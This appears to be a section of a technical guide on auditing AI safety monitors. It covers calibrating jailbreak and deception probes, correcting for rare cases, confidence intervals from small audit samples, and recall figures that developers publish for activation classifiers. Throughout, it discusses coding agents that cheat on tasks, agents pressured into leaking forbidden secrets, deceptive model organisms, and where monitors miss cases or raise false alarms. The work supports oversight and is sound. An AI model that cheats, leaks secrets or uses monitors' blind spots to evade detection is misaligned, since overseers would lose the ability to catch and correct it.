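Data affect a detector through the reference set used to compute its scores, as well as through the threshold. MTK's developers released it with a fixed random seed for each model, and the seed determines the reference prompts, among other things. *Beyond AUROC* repeated the evaluation with 50 seeds and found that the released seed ranked first by average AUROC for three models and second for the fourth. The paper doesn't speculate about how the developers chose the seeds, but the released version's results are likely to be better than those from a typical seed.

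The average AUROC varied little between seeds, but the TPR for a single family could vary widely. On Mistral, the TPR for SAA ranged from 0% to 100%, even when only the reference prompts changed. Some of the variation elsewhere was no larger than expected from the choice of test prompts.

To test for a causal effect, the researchers replaced 200 of the 800 malicious reference prompts and reset the threshold each time. The control replaced them with other ordinary malicious prompts, and the intervention replaced them with prompts resembling SAA that were not in the test set. Each figure is an average over three sets of reference prompts.

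| Model | SAA TPR, ordinary replacements | SAA TPR, SAA-like replacements | Average TPR on the other families, ordinary | Average TPR on the other families, SAA-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.0% | 70.6% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100.0% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 35.7% | 32.4% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 0.9% | 100.0% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

Adding examples of the SAA attack made the detector catch it on three models, but on two of those, coverage of the other attack families fell by six or seven points. On Mistral, the same change lowered coverage of the other families from 41.7% to 9.5% and did not improve coverage of SAA. An auditor who adds examples of a newly discovered kind of cheating therefore has to retest the detector on the old kinds.

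These side effects make more sense given that MTK flags departures from the usual pattern for harmless prompts and doesn't measure how malicious a prompt is. On the Llama models and Vicuna, SAA prompts had fewer malicious reference prompts near them than harmless prompts did. On Llama-2, part of the detector's apparent performance on SAA came from formatting faults in three reference entries. The AUROC for SAA fell when the researchers replaced those entries with ordinary malicious prompts.

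The evidence for a calibration problem is stronger than the evidence for any ranking of these detectors. The researchers had to adapt HiddenDetect, and GradSafe for three of the models, so the original versions might do better. They also couldn't reproduce MTK's original thresholding exactly. Families with as few as 19 prompts count as much in the averages as families of 500. The models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters and are several generations old. The attackers didn't try to evade the detectors, so the TPRs could be lower against someone who did. Finally, a detected attack wouldn't necessarily have caused harm. When the researchers checked 40 replies that an automated judge had called harmful, only 3 gave help that someone could act on.

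### Checking and correcting probabilities

The quantile rule uses only the order of the scores. An auditor also needs calibrated probabilities to say that a particular transcript has a 90% chance of containing cheating, or to fix a threshold at a probability such as 0.9. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, warn that a poorly calibrated detector may rank attacks correctly and still place many of them below the threshold. This warning applies to thresholds fixed in advance, since a threshold taken from the quantiles of the scores moves with them.

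A reliability diagram, or reliability curve, has one point for each group of labelled cases with similar assigned probabilities, for example 0.7 to 0.8. The probabilities are too high for groups below the diagonal and too low for groups above it. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the assigned probability and the observed frequency, weighted by the number of cases in each group.

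ECE can give a useless probe a perfect score. If half the cases are real and the probe assigns every case a probability of 0.5, its ECE is 0. The Brier score avoids this by averaging the squared difference between each probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a real case and 0 for a harmless one. Lower scores are better. The useless probe scores 0.25, while a probe that sorts the cases into two equal groups, assigns them 0.9 and 0.1, and is right about both frequencies scores 0.09. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) prefers the Brier score for this reason. The Brier score can also mislead when real cases are rare. At a prevalence of 0.1%, assigning 0 to everything scores 0.001, so an auditor should compare a probe's score with that of a constant guess.

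Temperature scaling corrects probabilities that are too extreme or too timid. It divides every score by a number T before converting it to a probability:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−score/T))

The auditor chooses the T that works best on labelled examples kept apart from the training data. The correction can be large. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), the best T for Gemma 3 12B's confidence in its answers to questions about latitude was 3.3, which lowers a raw confidence of 95% to about 71%.

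Temperature scaling always leaves a score of 0 at a probability of 0.5, so it can't correct a probe whose probabilities are all too high. Platt scaling can, because it also adds a constant to the rescaled score, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains. Neither method changes the ranking of scores if the scale is positive, so recalibrating a probe this way doesn't help it catch more cases at a given false positive rate.

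Raw probe scores can need a lot of correction. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes to recognise false medical statements in four models. Platt scaling reduced the average ECE from 0.341 to 0.135, still above their benchmark of 0.05 for good calibration. The 0.135 may overstate the remaining miscalibration because the final test set had about 100 statements. With that many statements spread over ten groups, even perfectly calibrated probabilities can produce an ECE of roughly 0.1 by chance.

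### Calibration of probes for high-stakes conversations

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) show in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* how calibration varies between datasets. They define an interaction as high-stakes if the text indicates that it might lead to significant harm. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with conversations written by GPT-4o and tested them on six other datasets. The mean AUROC was above 0.91, but at a false positive rate of 1% the best probe detected only 43% of high-stakes cases. The best language model used as a classifier detected 55% but required far more compute.

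Most of the calibration curves were above the diagonal, so the probes generally assigned high-stakes conversations too low a probability. Calibration was particularly poor on two datasets, MTS and Mental Health. MTS, a set of medical dialogues, has only 86 test examples, so each point on its curve depends on a handful of cases. Mental Health has 540 examples, and the probes also ranked them less accurately than nearly all the language models did. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that the probes never properly learned what makes the Mental Health texts high-stakes, a problem that rescaling the probabilities would not fix.

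GPT-4o also labeled the test sets, so the curves measure agreement with GPT-4o, not with what happened after the conversations. The researchers removed ambiguous conversations and kept equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes ones. Real traffic contains many ambiguous conversations and probably far fewer high-stakes ones, so the curves could look quite different there.

Adding labelled examples from the intended use improved the ranking. For the four datasets with examples set aside, the researchers further trained an existing probe on a few of them. As few as 32 examples, half of them high-stakes, raised the mean AUROC, and with more examples the probes overtook Llama-3.3-70B used as a classifier. The artificial conversations were still worth including even with 256 real examples.

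An auditor who does further training needs a separate set of examples to reset the threshold afterwards, since the training changes the scores. Finding 16 high-stakes conversations is also much easier than finding 16 cases in which a model certainly deceived someone.

### Errors that cancel in the average

A reliability curve for a whole dataset can look good because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a probe assigns a 0.7 probability of cheating to each of 100 transcripts, 50 from programming tasks and 50 from spreadsheet tasks. If 45 of the programming transcripts and 25 of the spreadsheet transcripts contain cheating, the overall rate is 70%, which matches the probe's probability. But 0.7 is too low for the programming tasks, where the rate is 90%, and too high for the spreadsheet tasks, where it is 50%.

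Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, looked for such groups without specifying them in advance. Their method trains a small network to place inputs with similar calibration errors close together, then averages the errors among neighbours. They used it to find regions where a model was overconfident or underconfident, testing 12 language models on four benchmarks (48 combinations). In 18 combinations, the calibration error in the worse of the two regions exceeded the overall error by at least 0.06, and that region contained 41% of the test examples on average. Picking the worse region exaggerates the gap somewhat, because one region will look worse partly by chance.

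Temperature scaling improved overall calibration but was less reliable within the regions, and it often worsened calibration for inputs whose original probabilities were good. This is expected because it applies the same correction to every input with the same score. Correcting each region separately worked better.

These results concern models' confidence in their own answers, and nobody has shown that probes have hidden regions of the same size. The method also needs many labelled examples, which an auditor of deception won't have. A simpler check is to draw separate reliability curves for obvious groups, such as task types, languages and lengths. This check can find problems but can't rule them out. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences between replies, comparing the "helpful" and "harmless" subsets did not reveal the errors that the method found in Qwen3-8B's confidence.

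A threshold's overall false positive rate (FPR) can also hide a higher rate on some kinds of task. In the AgentDojo test, a monitor that used only visible text had an FPR of 2.7% overall but 14.3% on tasks in the messaging program Slack. The difference is uncertain because the monitor raised only two false alarms, both on Slack tasks.

### Correcting for rare cases

Researchers usually train and test probes on data in which about half the cases are positive. In an audit, positive cases may be one in a thousand, and the probe's probabilities would then be too high. Bayes' rule corrects for this difference. The correction is simplest in odds, where a probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p).

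The odds that a case with a given score is real equal the odds before seeing the score times the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is the frequency of that score among real cases divided by its frequency among harmless ones. Let π₁ be the prevalence of real cases in the training data and π₂ their prevalence in deployment.

training odds = likelihood ratio × π₁/(1 − π₁)

deployment odds = likelihood ratio × π₂/(1 − π₂)

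Dividing the second equation by the first removes the likelihood ratio:

deployment odds = training odds × [π₂/(1 − π₂)] / [π₁/(1 − π₁)]

A probability of 0.9 from a probe trained on balanced data is equivalent to odds of 9, with prior odds of 1 in training. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the prior odds in deployment are 1/999, so the corrected odds are 9/999 and the corrected probability is about 0.9%. The table gives the same calculation for other values.

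| Probability from balanced training data | At 10% prevalence | At 2% prevalence | At 0.1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 15.5% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 91.7% | 66.9% | 9.0% |
| 0.999 | 99.1% | 95.3% | 50% |

The correction multiplies all odds by the same number, which is the same as adding a constant to every score. It doesn't change the ranking, the TPR or the FPR at a given threshold. But it can turn a probe that underestimated the stakes on a balanced test set, as McKenzie and colleagues' probes did, into one that greatly overestimates them on ordinary traffic. McKenzie and colleagues also chose uncertain cases for a second opinion by sending the conversations with scores closest to the median to a language model. This makes sense when half the cases are high-stakes, but it would need to change when only one in a thousand is, because the median conversation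 is then an ordinary harmless one.

The formula assumes that the original probabilities were calibrated at the training prevalence and that only the prevalence changes. Real and harmless cases must each have the same score distribution in deployment as in training. The drift from Dolly to ToxicChat shows how this can fail for harmless cases. If harmless transcripts reach a given high score three times as often in deployment as in training, while real cases reach it as often as before, the likelihood ratio at that score falls to a third of its training value, and the 0.9% in the example should be about 0.3%.

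The auditor also has to supply the prevalence, which is often what the audit is meant to find out. One option is to give a range. If the agent cheats in 0.1% to 2% of transcripts, a probability of 0.9 from balanced data becomes anything from 0.9% to 15.5%. At a prevalence of 0.1%, only the most extreme scores make a case more likely real than not, and these scores are the hardest to verify. To confirm that a training probability of 0.999 is accurate, a researcher would need thousands of cases with scores that high to see even a few harmless ones.

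## Estimating error rates from a limited audit sample

An auditor can rarely review more than a few thousand transcripts, yet the audit's claims may cover millions. When cheating is rare, those claims depend on error rates so small that the auditor can barely measure them with a sample of that size.

### A million transcripts

Suppose the coding agent produces a million transcripts and cheats in 1,000 of them (0.1%), leaving 999,000 harmless. The probe has a TPR of 80%. Its threshold has a nominal FPR of 1%, but the actual FPR could easily be 4%, given how far thresholds drift between curated prompts and real ones.

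| | FPR of 1% | FPR of 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating, flagged | 800 | 800 |
| Cheating, not flagged | 200 | 200 |
| Harmless, flagged | 9,990 | 39,960 |
| All flags | 10,790 | 40,760 |
| Precision | 7.4% | 2.0% |

*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026), which is about datasets built by automatic detectors, gives the general formula:

precision = (prevalence × TPR) / [prevalence × TPR + (1 − prevalence) × FPR]

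For half of the flags in this example to be real, the FPR would have to be about 0.08%. Raising the threshold can't always lower it that far. As *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out, some monitors give the highest possible score to a share of harmless cases, and any threshold that flags anything then has an FPR of at least that share.

On a test set with equal numbers of cheating and harmless transcripts, the same probe with an FPR of 1% would have a precision of 98.8%. At a prevalence of 0.1%, its flags make poor training data. If the auditor trained a new probe using the 10,790 flagged transcripts as examples of cheating, 93% of those examples would be harmless.

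### From the flag rate to the prevalence

Before anyone reviews the flags, the auditor knows only the flag rate, which mixes real cases with false alarms:

flag rate = prevalence × TPR + (1 − prevalence) × FPR

Solving for the prevalence gives an estimate that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests:

prevalence = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

When the realized FPR is 1%, the flag rate is 1.079% and the estimate is (0.01079 − 0.01)/0.79, or 0.1%, which is correct. When the realized FPR is 4% but the auditor still assumes 1%, the flag rate is 4.076% and the estimate is (0.04076 − 0.01)/0.79, or 3.9%, about 39 times the true rate. The auditor would report about 39,000 transcripts with cheating instead of 1,000.

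Assuming an FPR of 4% when the realized FPR is 1% gives an estimated prevalence of −3.8%. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes that a negative value is meaningless as a prevalence, but it suggests that the assumed FPR is too high for this traffic. Assuming an FPR that is too low produces no such sign.

An error in the TPR matters much less here. If the true TPR were 60% and the auditor assumed 80%, with the FPR correct at 1%, the estimate would be 0.075% instead of 0.1%.

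When a detector is weak, TPR − FPR is small, and dividing by it magnifies every error. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured this difference for two language models that graded other models' exam answers. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.67, and for one grader it was 0.09 on Gemma 3's biology answers but 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's. In biology, correcting both models' results with error rates measured on only one model's answers produced a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was more accurate. An auditor who measures a probe's error rates on one model and applies them to another takes the same risk.

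### How precisely a small sample fixes a rate

Every error rate in these formulas is estimated from a sample, so it needs a confidence interval. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval contains every rate under which a result at least as extreme as the observed one would not be too improbable.

Suppose the probe raises no false alarms on 300 harmless transcripts. By the same calculation that set the minimum size of a calibration set, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the FPR is below about 1%. The rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of cases, gives nearly the same answer. For the TPR, suppose the probe detects 10 of 10 model organisms. If the true TPR is p, the chance of this is p^10, which falls to 5% when p is 74%, so the probe could still miss about a quarter of such models. Supporting a TPR of at least 95% with the same confidence would require 59 detections out of 59.

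When some cases go each way, the Wilson interval is a good choice. With an observed share s, n cases and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

[s + z²/(2n) ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

The probe that caught 16 of 20 cheating transcripts has a Wilson interval of 58–92% for its TPR and an exact interval of 56–94%. The textbook formula, s ± z√(s(1 − s)/n), gives 62–98%, and for 10 of 10 it gives a zero-width interval at 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) tested intervals on simulated evaluations of 3 to 100 questions and found that the textbook formula failed on small samples, while Wilson intervals contained the true rate about as often as they should. The exact interval is wider because it guarantees at least the stated confidence, so it is better for a certificate.

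With intervals this wide, it is hard to correct a flag rate when cheating is rare. Suppose the auditor measures the FPR on 1,000 harmless transcripts from the same traffic and gets 10 false alarms. The exact interval is 0.48% to 1.83%. Putting each end into the Rogan–Gladen formula with the flag rate of 1.079% gives a prevalence range from below zero to 0.75%. The auditor would need about 240,000 harmless transcripts to estimate the prevalence to within 0.05 percentage points.

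The TPR and the flag rate are also uncertain. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) includes all three sources of uncertainty in one interval. In that study, a language model judged whether comments by different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. In each of 10,000 rounds, a program redrew the papers at random, redrew both error rates from their sampling distributions and recalculated the prevalence. The middle 95% of the results formed the interval. The procedure assumes that the error rates are the same on the calibration examples and the rest of the data, so it would not have detected the drift from 1% to 4%.

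Reviewing a random sample of flags takes much less work than measuring the FPR that precisely. At an FPR of 1%, about 74 of 1,000 randomly chosen flags would be real. The Wilson interval for that share is 5.9–9.2%, which means 640 to 990 real cases among all the flags. Dividing by a TPR of 80% gives a prevalence of 0.08–0.12%. At an FPR of 4%, reviewing 1,000 flags gives about 0.07–0.16%. Drift in the threshold makes this estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because the reviewers discard the false alarms. However, any error in the TPR carries over to the estimate.

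### Counting the cases that the probe missed

In the 1% case, the probe leaves 989,210 transcripts unflagged, and 200 of them contain cheating. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged transcripts would contain about 0.2 real cases on average, and 82% of such samples would contain none. Finding none in 1,000 is compatible with up to about 2,960 missed cases. Even if the auditor knows that the probe caught exactly 800 cases, the TPR could then be as low as 21%. The auditor would have to review about 50,000 unflagged transcripts to expect to find ten missed cases.

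Lawyers have the same problem when they search large collections for relevant documents. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) warns that a small sample often contains no missed documents, which misleadingly makes the search look perfect. Anyone who reports only the point estimate for their own work therefore has an incentive to take a smaller sample. An auditor should report the confidence interval and the number of unflagged transcripts reviewed.

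The EU's Digital Services Act requires social media companies to report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automatic content filters. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, argue that these indicators should include the share of violations that a filter catches. To keep the cost of estimating this share down, they use a classifier's scores to divide posts into groups, sample the groups at different rates and weight the results to account for those rates.

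For the coding agent, suppose the 20,000 highest-scoring unflagged transcripts contain 150 of the 200 missed cases. The auditor reviews 2,000 of these and 2,000 of the other 969,210. The high-scoring sample yields about 15 cases, and because the auditor reviewed one in ten of those transcripts, the estimate for that group is 150. The low-scoring sample will probably contain none. The estimated TPR is then 800 of 950, or 84%, which is close to the true 80%. But finding none in the low-scoring sample is also consistent with up to about 1,450 missed cases in that group, which would put the TPR at 33%. If the auditor found one case in that sample, it would count as 485 and lower the estimate to 56%.

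Weighted sampling gives unbiased counts if every transcript has a known chance of selection above zero. It saves work only if the score used to set those chances ranks most of the missed cases fairly high. A probe's own score may be unreliable for the cases it misses, so a score from a different tool is better. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021), which uses weighted sampling to estimate classifiers' performance on rare categories, warns that many neural networks are poorly calibrated, especially for those categories.

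The auditor also has to decide how strongly to favour high-scoring transcripts for human review. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) finds that the chance of review should be proportional to the standard deviation of the human label. If a transcript contains cheating with probability p, that standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). A transcript with a probability of 1% should therefore be about ten times as likely to be reviewed as one with 0.01%, even though it is a hundred times as likely to contain cheating.

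Alternatively, the auditor can plant transcripts known to contain cheating and count how many the probe flags. If it flags 80 of 100, the Wilson interval for its detection rate is 71–87%, a precision that random sampling could not practically match. But this estimate applies to the agent's real cheating only if the planted cases are as easy to detect as the real ones. Planting more cases narrows the interval but does not correct for any difference in how easy they are to detect.

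| Method | What it measures well | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Random unflagged transcripts | The agent's real cheating, if the sample is very large | Reviewers recognise cheating that the probe missed |
| Sampling weighted by score | Real cheating that scores fairly high | The same, plus a known chance of selection for every transcript |
| Planted cases | Kinds of cheating that the auditor can produce | Planted cases score like real ones |

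Planted cases and weighted sampling are worth using together because each can expose a fault in the other. If the probe catches 80% of the planted cases but weighted sampling suggests it missed 600 real cases, for a TPR of 57%, the planted cases were probably too easy.

A certificate that the agent doesn't cheat also depends on the TPR. Suppose reviewers examine every flag from 3,000 transcripts and confirm no cheating. Detected cheating is then below about 0.1%, and dividing by a TPR of at least 74% gives an upper limit of 0.135% for all cheating. Because this uses two 95% limits, the combined confidence may be as low as 90%. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a language model that checked a company's conversational agents caught only about a fifth of known kinds of defect, and it reported no defects in one set of conversations. The paper concludes that a report of no defects can't limit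 the true rate without independent human data. A lower limit on the TPR supplies the missing information.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result helps distinguish between two possible rates of harm. A clean result on 520 prompts is 77% as likely if the model does harm on 0.1% of prompts as if it does harm on 0.05%, so it hardly helps to decide between those rates. The same result is only about 7% as likely at a rate of 1% as at 0.5%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate over the higher one.

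### Tokens, calls and transcripts

An error rate needs a unit, such as a transcript, token or action. The rates for the million transcripts count each transcript once, but many probes score every token or action, which gives each transcript more chances of a false alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* gives a 40.1% chance of at least one false alarm in ten harmless actions if the FPR is 5% per action and the errors are independent. Without independence, the chance can be anywhere from 5% to 50%, so the auditor has to measure it.

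Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, reports results for a probe on Qwen3-32B. One agent repeatedly asks a second agent for a secret that the second agent's operator has forbidden it to share. Before each call to the model, the probe tries to predict whether that call will reveal the secret. On test episodes, it caught 31 of 38 leaking calls (82%). It also flagged 5.5% of the calls in episodes where the agent never gave in. Of all its flags, 24% were correct. About 2% of the calls were leaks. If only 0.1% were, the same error rates would mean that about 1.5% of flags were correct.

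Those false flags, on 5.5% of calls, were spread over 59% of the episodes in which the agent never gave in. These episodes had a median of 23 calls, so independent errors at the nominal rate of 5% would have affected about 69% of them. The 5.5% rate is tolerable for an overseer who sends single calls to a reviewer, but an overseer who shuts down the agent at every flag would stop most of the harmless episodes. To show the trade-off, Raghav used the test data to choose a threshold that flagged only about one harmless episode in twenty, and it caught 26% of the leaking episodes. A threshold set on the training episodes instead flagged 29% of the harmless test episodes.

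The unit also determines how many cases the auditor really has. Audit transcripts often come from templates, in which the same task appears with different details, and a probe that raises a false alarm on one version tends to do so on others. The design effect measures how much information this costs:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of transcripts per template, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. With 1,000 transcripts from 20 templates, m is 50. If ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 10.8, and the effective sample is 1,000/10.8, or about 93. A measured FPR of 5% then has a margin of about 4.4 percentage points either way instead of 1.4. More transcripts from the same templates would hardly help, since the effective sample cannot exceed 20/0.2 = 100. Spreading the same 1,000 transcripts over 40 templates would raise the effective sample to about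 172.

Kaur advises against using an effective sample size in the exact interval, which requires a whole number of independent cases, and recommends a model that includes the correlation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula that adjusts the standard error using the results themselves. *GYROval* (2026) says such formulas need about 50 groups, so with only 20 templates the adjusted standard error is probably still too small.

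Formulas of this kind don't work when the probe raises no false alarms, because the results then contain no variation from which to estimate ρ. Treating the 1,000 transcripts as independent would give a 95% upper bound of 0.3% on the FPR. A more cautious approach is to count templates. None of the 20 templates produced a false alarm, so with 95% confidence, fewer than 14% of such templates would produce at least one false alarm in 50 transcripts.

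Reports sometimes mix units, such as prompts and responses. Kaur describes a test of Claude 2 in which 4 of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt and didn't publish how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. The exact confidence interval for the share of prompts is 0.33–3.09%, but users receive responses, and nobody outside Anthropic can calculate the share of responses that were harmful.

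### Claims about a whole model

Suppose an audit uses a probe to distinguish deceptive models from benign ones, and the probe flags 6.5% of one model's transcripts. With a million transcripts, the sampling margin of error is only 0.05 percentage points, but this doesn't show whether 6.5% is unusual. In the forum post *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability*, Boxo argues that the auditor needs the distribution of scores among benign models. If ten benign models have flag rates between 2% and 9% on the same tasks, 6.5% is not unusual.

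Each model counts as one case in this comparison, however many transcripts it produces. A benign model from the same population would have a higher flag rate than all k comparison models with probability 1/(k + 1), just as with a null made of randomized networks. Reducing that probability to 5% takes at least 19 benign comparison models, and with ten it is about 9%.

Finding comparable models is difficult. Boxo notes that models trained in different ways may differ in the length, style or even language of their outputs, any of which can change a probe's scores. The auditor also has to assume that the comparison models are benign, and that label is open to the same doubts as deception labels on single transcripts. Ten flawed model organisms made from one base model with one training recipe are like ten transcripts from one template, so detecting all ten doesn't support a TPR of 74% for flawed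 models in general.

### Mistakes by the reviewers

The calculations so far assume that reviewers make no mistakes. Suppose instead that they recognise all cheating but also wrongly see cheating in 1% of harmless transcripts. This error rate cut the measured TPR from 80% to about 55% in the example of 1,000 transcripts. Among the 10,790 flags, it adds a tolerable 100 or so false confirmations to the 800 real cases. In the sample of 1,000 unflagged transcripts, it produces about 10 false finds, compared with an expected 0.2 real ones. Scaling up to all unflagged transcripts then gives roughly 10,000 missed cases and an estimated TPR of 8%.

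A second, independent review of every apparent miss removes most of these errors and takes little work, because only about ten transcripts need it. Asking the same language model again is not an independent review, because a model that misjudges a transcript usually makes the same mistake again. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), language models rated each item ten times, and on one benchmark the ten ratings contained as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

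Correcting for reviewers' errors with the Rogan–Gladen formula works poorly when cases are rare. In the study of scientific reviews, the language model wrongly called 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs similar, so its true rate of this error could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%. That range may be narrow enough when similar pairs are common, but not for finding one missed case in 5,000.

### Choosing the best layer on the test data

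An auditor who tries a probe at several layers and reports the best result will usually overstate its performance. Suppose probes at five layers all have a true TPR of 80%, and the auditor tests each on 20 cheating transcripts. If their errors are independent, the best of the five results will average about 90%. Probes at neighbouring layers tend to make the same mistakes, so the overstatement is likely to be smaller in practice.

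The exaggeration from choosing settings on the test data varies widely. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), on models of brain recordings, compared layers chosen on the test data with layers chosen on separate validation data. Choosing on the test data raised the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by up to 0.191. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) made a similar check on probes for correct answers and found almost no exaggeration, with differences in AUROC of +0.005 on one model and −0.026 on another. Most of the settings compared in that study performed alike.

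Deception probes can be far more sensitive to the choice of layer. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), one probe on Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.505 at layer 5 and 0.956 at layer 36 on the same evaluation. On another evaluation, it scored 0.292 at layer 5 and 0.000 at layer 36. An auditor who picked the better layer for each evaluation after seeing the results would report a detector that nobody could have chosen in advance. Auditors can avoid this by choosing the layer, threshold and any other settings on one set of transcripts and measuring the error rates on another, with all transcripts from one template in the same set.

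### Tests that change as the auditor learns

Human auditors rarely follow a fixed plan. They try a few tasks, notice that the agent behaves oddly on spreadsheets, try more spreadsheets and stop when they have seen enough. This is an efficient way to find faults, but the usual statistics don't apply to it. Someone who recalculates a p-value after every case and stops when it looks significant will eventually get a significant result even if nothing is wrong. And because the auditor looks for trouble, the share of bad cases in the sample doesn't measure how often the agent fails overall.

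*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that stays valid no matter how the auditor chooses cases or when they stop. The test treats the audit as a series of bets. Suppose the developer claims that the agent behaves well at least 90% of the time in every group of tasks that makes up 5% or more of its work. The auditor suspects that in some group the rate is only 70%, and starts with a stake of 1.

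1. Before each case, the auditor picks a group and draws a task from it at random.
2. If the agent misbehaves, the stake is multiplied by 0.3/0.1, which is 3.
3. If it behaves well, the stake is multiplied by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78.
4. If the stake ever reaches 20, the auditor rejects the claim.

If the agent behaves well exactly 90% of the time, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.78, which is 1, so the auditor can't expect to gain. The chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, whatever the auditor does. Four failures in nine cases bring the stake past 20, to about 23.

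In simulations with a planted weakness, an auditor who already knew its location needed about 15 to 25 cases. Zhou and colleagues also tested a system that extracts social information from clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category. Their automatic auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without seeing the categories.

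Passing such a test is harder to interpret. The method also tests the auditor's claim that the chosen strategy will find a weak group within a set number of cases, and the system passes this audit if that claim is rejected. A pass shows that the system has no weak group only if the auditor would have found one, and in the simulations, auditors with fixed sampling plans often passed systems that had a planted weakness. The experiments also looked only for groups that made up at least 5% of inputs. If an agent cheats in 0.1% of its transcripts and all the cheating falls within one such group, the cheating rate in that group is at most 2%, so this test could contradict the developer's claim only if the developer promised more than 98% good behaviour.

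To estimate an average rate from an adaptive audit, an auditor has to draw cases at random and record each one's probability of selection. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* uses these probabilities to correct for uneven sampling, and its confidence interval stays valid if the auditor stops early. OpenAI's auditor agents search for failures without recording selection probabilities, so their findings show that a failure can happen but not how often. Kaur counts a whole campaign of this kind as one trial, even if it includes a hundred attempts, because each attempt depends on earlier results.

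## Error rates that developers publish for activation monitors

Some developers now run probes on live traffic. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each described probes that screen user requests or the answers their models are about to give, and Goodfire has built probes that detect reward hacking. An outside auditor usually has to judge such a monitor from the developer's published figures, so it matters how much the auditor could recompute from them. A sparse disclosure isn't evidence of a bad monitor, because the developer may have measured more than it published or withheld details that would help attackers.

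### OpenAI's activation classifiers

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes activation classifiers for Sol and Terra, two of the three GPT-5.6 models. In higher-risk uses, the classifiers can pause an answer while a separate check determines whether it is harmful. They also work alongside an older kind of classifier to detect conversations about biology or cybersecurity. If either kind flags a conversation, a language model called the safety reasoner determines whether to block the response.

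The card reports that the whole system had a recall (true positive rate) of 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity. In the preview version of the card, OpenAI gave the same figure for biology but 81.6% for cybersecurity.

These figures don't reveal how many cases the probe catches. Suppose the probe flags a share p of the real cases, the older classifier flags a share t of those the probe missed, and the reasoner blocks a share r of the real cases that reach it. Then

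system recall = [p + (1 − p) × t] × r

If the probe catches 95% of cases, the older classifier adds nothing and the reasoner blocks 85% of the flagged cases, the system's recall is about 81%. It is also about 81% if the probe catches only 40%, the older classifier catches 92% of the rest and the reasoner again blocks 85%. Because the reasoner can't block more cases than the classifiers flag, an outsider can conclude only that the classifiers together flagged at least 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases.

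The card also gives separate figures for checking the user's prompt and the model's output. In cybersecurity, these are 74.9% and 79.8%. The overall figure is higher than both, so it probably counts a case as caught if either check catches it. If the two checks missed cases independently, both would miss only about 5% of cases. The system missed 19.4%, so the checks mostly fail on the same cases, and using both catches only slightly more than checking the output alone.

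OpenAI deliberately made the test set difficult. It contains borderline or plausibly high-risk cases derived from real traffic, conversations from OpenAI's investigators, and synthetic examples. Recall on more obvious misuse could therefore be higher. The section on monitor performance doesn't give the number of cases, a confidence interval, a threshold, a false positive rate or the probe's own recall. The margin of error on the 80.6% recall would be about 8 percentage points with 100 cases and under 2 with 2,000. Without the number of cases, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the change from 81.6% is more than sampling error.

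OpenAI says that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and that they can inconvenience harmless users. Because the card omits the monitor's false positive rate (FPR), an outsider can't tell how much of the increase consists of false alarms. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI replays a random sample of ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often Sol will produce disallowed content. Running the monitor on a similar sample would give a flag rate, and reviewing the flags would show how many were false. OpenAI says its internal report contains details that could help attackers. That is a good reason to withhold thresholds, but a weaker one for withholding a sample size or the FPR on ordinary traffic.

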